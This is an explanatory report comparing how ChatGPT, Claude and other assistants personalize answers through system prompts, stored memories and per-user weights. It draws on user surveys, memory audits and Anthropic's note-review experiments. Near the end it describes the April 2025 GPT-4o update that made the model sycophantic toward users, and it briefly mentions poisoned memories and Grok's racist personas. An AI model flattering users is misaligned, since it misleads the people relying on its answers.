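Nearly 79 percent of participants wanted some influence over the system prompt, but few wanted to write it. One participant did not want "to act as a developer for the AI". The most popular option, chosen by 20.2 percent, was to set preferences without writing the prompt from scratch. Another 14.7 percent wanted to choose among ready-made options, 13.8 percent wanted the prompt to adapt automatically, and 8.3 percent wanted unrestricted editing.

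These answers are about imagined controls, and people who want a control may not use it. The survey also didn't ask about weight updates. A menu setting for short answers could change a line in the prompt or the strength of an adapter, and Ruth might not care which. The results support making preferences visible and adjustable. This is easier with text, but the results don't support using text in every case.

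### Memory in ChatGPT and its rivals

ChatGPT has several kinds of stored guidance, which differ in who writes the text and how the user can change it.

| Feature | Who writes it | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Custom instructions | The user | Edit the text directly |
| Saved memories, from April 2024 | ChatGPT, with or without a request | View and delete individual entries |
| Memory based on chat history, from April 2025 | A background process | Turn it off or delete the chats it draws on |
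| Memory summary, from June 2026 | A background process | Correct it, ask ChatGPT not to mention something, or delete it and turn memory off |

OpenAI's *Dreaming* reports that ChatGPT used to write saved memories only during conversations, and that they often went out of date. A user who asked for restaurants while in Singapore might still get suggestions for Singapore after going home. A background process called dreaming now draws on many conversations and revises stored memories over time. After the trip, for example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

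Saved memories could also contradict one another. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* quotes OpenAI's example of a user whose memories included both training for a marathon and spraining an ankle. Under the old system, users had to resolve these conflicts themselves.

OpenAI tests its memory on whether ChatGPT recalls facts, follows preferences and takes account of the passage of time, and it reports that the 2026 version is better than earlier ones. One test checks whether a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas gets vegetarian ones. These tests measure whether ChatGPT uses memories correctly, but the 87-person study shows that people may still prefer an answer that doesn't use them.

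With the new design, Ruth can type "I eat fish now" into the summary, but the summary may omit details that ChatGPT can still use, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT bring up a subject less often but doesn't delete the source. To remove a preference completely, Ruth may have to delete the saved memory and any chats and files that mention it, and disconnect any app that contains it. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

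Some users relied on the older list of saved memories because they could control its exact wording. In the OpenAI forum discussion *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one person described having used saved memories as a "lightweight configuration layer" and called the switch to a summary disruptive. One complaint doesn't show how common the problem is, but a summary that software keeps rewriting is a poor place for a rule that should never change. Custom instructions suit such rules better. OpenAI has kept them and also lets some users switch back to the old list.

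Other assistants have handled memory differently. *Google and Anthropic Are Fixing AI's Biggest Flaw* (Harvey, 2025) reported that in August 2025 Google's Gemini began to learn from past chats by default, while Claude searched them only when users asked. Claude's memory is now on by default too. According to Engadget's *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions*, users can edit Claude's memories by topic, and it doesn't save sensitive subjects such as health or religion unless they allow it. This protects privacy but could also exclude some of the most important dietary rules, such as those that follow from an illness or a faith.

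### What ChatGPT saved

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how ChatGPT selects what to save. They analysed 2,050 saved memories from the chat histories of 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had obtained their data under EU privacy law and donated it. For each memory, the researchers searched the user's preceding message for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget". They found an explicit request for 84 memories, so ChatGPT had saved the other 96 percent without a detected request.

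A keyword search can miss requests, especially in other languages. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) searched in several languages and allowed for misspellings, and they still found a similar share, over 95 percent, among 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. These findings are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later description of saved memories as relying on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something.

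GPT-4o labelled about 38 percent of the memories in the first audit as recording a user's desire, a category that includes preferences and goals. It found information about the user's mental state in 52 percent of the memories, and 73 percent of those recorded a desire.

The accuracy of the memories is harder to establish. GPT-4o compared each one with the user's full history and rated 77 percent as directly stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as logically inferred, 5 percent as weakly supported and 4 percent as unsupported. Some of the unsupported memories may have been correct, because GPT-4o didn't have access to files users had uploaded.

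Dash, Wu and colleagues also report that 84 percent of memories were directly grounded in what users had told ChatGPT. That figure comes from matching the words in each memory against the user's history, which included earlier memories. If ChatGPT saved something false and later saved it again, the second memory would look well supported because it matched the first. Matching only against the user's own messages in the same conversation lowers the figure to 63 percent.

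In the doubtful cases, a preference may be wrong before a system applies it. One person asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved that the user liked Nirvana. That is probably true, but the person could have been choosing music for someone else. If Ruth asked for jazz records for her father, the same inference would produce a false preference without any attacker. Zaman and Hoque report that ChatGPT also recorded temporary symptoms as lasting traits. If Ruth avoided milk for a week because of a stomach bug, ChatGPT might record a permanent restriction.

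Both audits cover memories saved before the June 2026 redesign, so they can't show whether the new system makes the same mistakes. Weight updates wouldn't avoid these mistakes, because a developer who trains an adapter on Ruth's conversations also has to work out whether the jazz was for her.

### Correcting notes from the record

Anthropic has also moved some of the work of remembering to the time between sessions. *The components of agent memory* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a model has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what will happen next. The researchers studied this with the video game Pokémon Red, in which players earn badges as they progress. Claude models could write notes in a folder and read them later.

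Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that after about 10,000 steps in a game, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had filled 413 files with nearly a million characters and earned one badge. Claude Fable 5 had written about 43,000 characters in ten files and earned four. Fable 5 mostly recorded strategies and rules that the game didn't display, while many of Sonnet's notes soon went out of date. But Fable 5 is a much newer and more capable model, so we can't tell from this comparison how much its shorter notes helped.

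A second experiment better isolates the effect of a wrong note. Claude had to cross a cave from west to east, but had recorded that a building near the western entrance was on the eastern side. So whenever it left that building, it acted as if it had already crossed the cave. It fell off the same ledge three times and then walked back to the previous town. The researchers then had Claude compare the same notes with a word-for-word log of the session. It found and corrected the error, and reached the city beyond the cave in just under 2,000 steps.

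Without such a review, a model may treat an error as fact in every later session, according to Portfolio's *Az emberihez hasonló „álmodással” kísérletezik az Anthropic az AI-ügynökeinél* (2026). The review uses considerable computing power and needs the original log, so a system that kept only the extracted notes would have nothing to check them against. If Ruth deletes her old chats for privacy, she may also delete the evidence that a note about her is wrong.

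Preferences are harder to check than a building's location. A log can show that Ruth asked for vegetarian food in January, but not that she still wants it in December. If the assistant's memory has been poisoned, the log may contain the false preference too.

### When a change reaches everyone

The cases so far concern text about one user. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, partly because the company had trained user feedback into the weights that all users share. OpenAI first changed the system prompt "to mitigate much of the negative impact quickly" (quoted by Neumann and colleagues), then withdrew the update for everyone.

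OpenAI edited the prompt quickly, but the edit only partly worked. The rollback replaced the weights responsible for the new manner, but it did so for everyone, including users who had enjoyed it.

The incident is weaker evidence about private adapters. If Ruth's own adapter began to flatter her, no one else would be affected or notice. Laboratory tests can measure sycophancy, but a company that relied on public complaints would probably learn of the problem later, if at all.

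Changes to a system prompt can also harm many users at once. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that on April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to its coding assistant's prompt telling the model to keep final replies to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic removed the line on April 20, after a broader set of tests showed a 3 percent drop in quality. We can't tell from users' complaints how much harm the line did by itself, because Anthropic had fixed two other faults earlier that month and all three felt to users like one gradual decline. The test result suggests that asking for short answers may lower quality, though it might not affect Ruth's recipes as it did computer code.

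Because a prompt is easy to edit, companies also need to control who can edit it. In July 2025, xAI's assistant Grok adopted racist personas, and the company blamed unauthorized changes to the system prompt.

### Whether assistants train weights for each user

OpenAI and Anthropic describe personalization in terms of text and other stored records. OpenAI lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps as possible sources for ChatGPT's memory, and its help page doesn't mention weights trained for an individual. Anthropic excludes weight changes from its definition of agent memory, according to 机器之心's Chinese-language report *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026). Companies don't disclose everything about their systems, so a large assistant could still train weights for each user.

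OpenAI may still train the models that all users share on chats and memories from personal accounts, unless the user turns off "Improve the model for everyone". *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, the original announcement of the memory feature, included a similar notice. Deleting a memory after it has been used in training doesn't undo its effect on the weights.

Few of these sources give reasons for avoiding private weights. Dash, Wu and colleagues call it "impractical" to train a model on each new user's data, but they say this only to explain their experimental setup and don't test the claim. Profile-to-PEFT generates an adapter in under a second, which suggests that at least the training time is avoidable.

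Cost also matters when preferences are stored as text. OpenAI cut the computing needed for dreaming to about a fifth of what it had been before offering the new system to free users. Storing and serving an adapter for each of several hundred million people would add to the expense, though OpenAI doesn't give this as a reason for its design.

Control is another likely reason. In *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, Anthropic says developers can export memories as files, trace each one to the session it came from and restore earlier versions. Developers could also keep old versions of an adapter, but they couldn't easily trace a preference in it to a particular conversation.

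Researchers make most of the case for private weights, citing faster answers, shorter prompts and preferences that stay the same for a long time. Google has studied adapters generated on a user's phone, but that research isn't evidence that a product uses them.

Few people, if any, have used a private adapter in a major assistant, so deployed assistants provide almost no evidence about weight updates. OpenAI can compare its old memory with its new one, and the 87-person study compared text memories with no memories, but neither comparison includes a private adapter. Wrong and outdated notes are well documented partly because so many people use assistants that keep them. The lack of similar reports about private adapters is not evidence that they work better.
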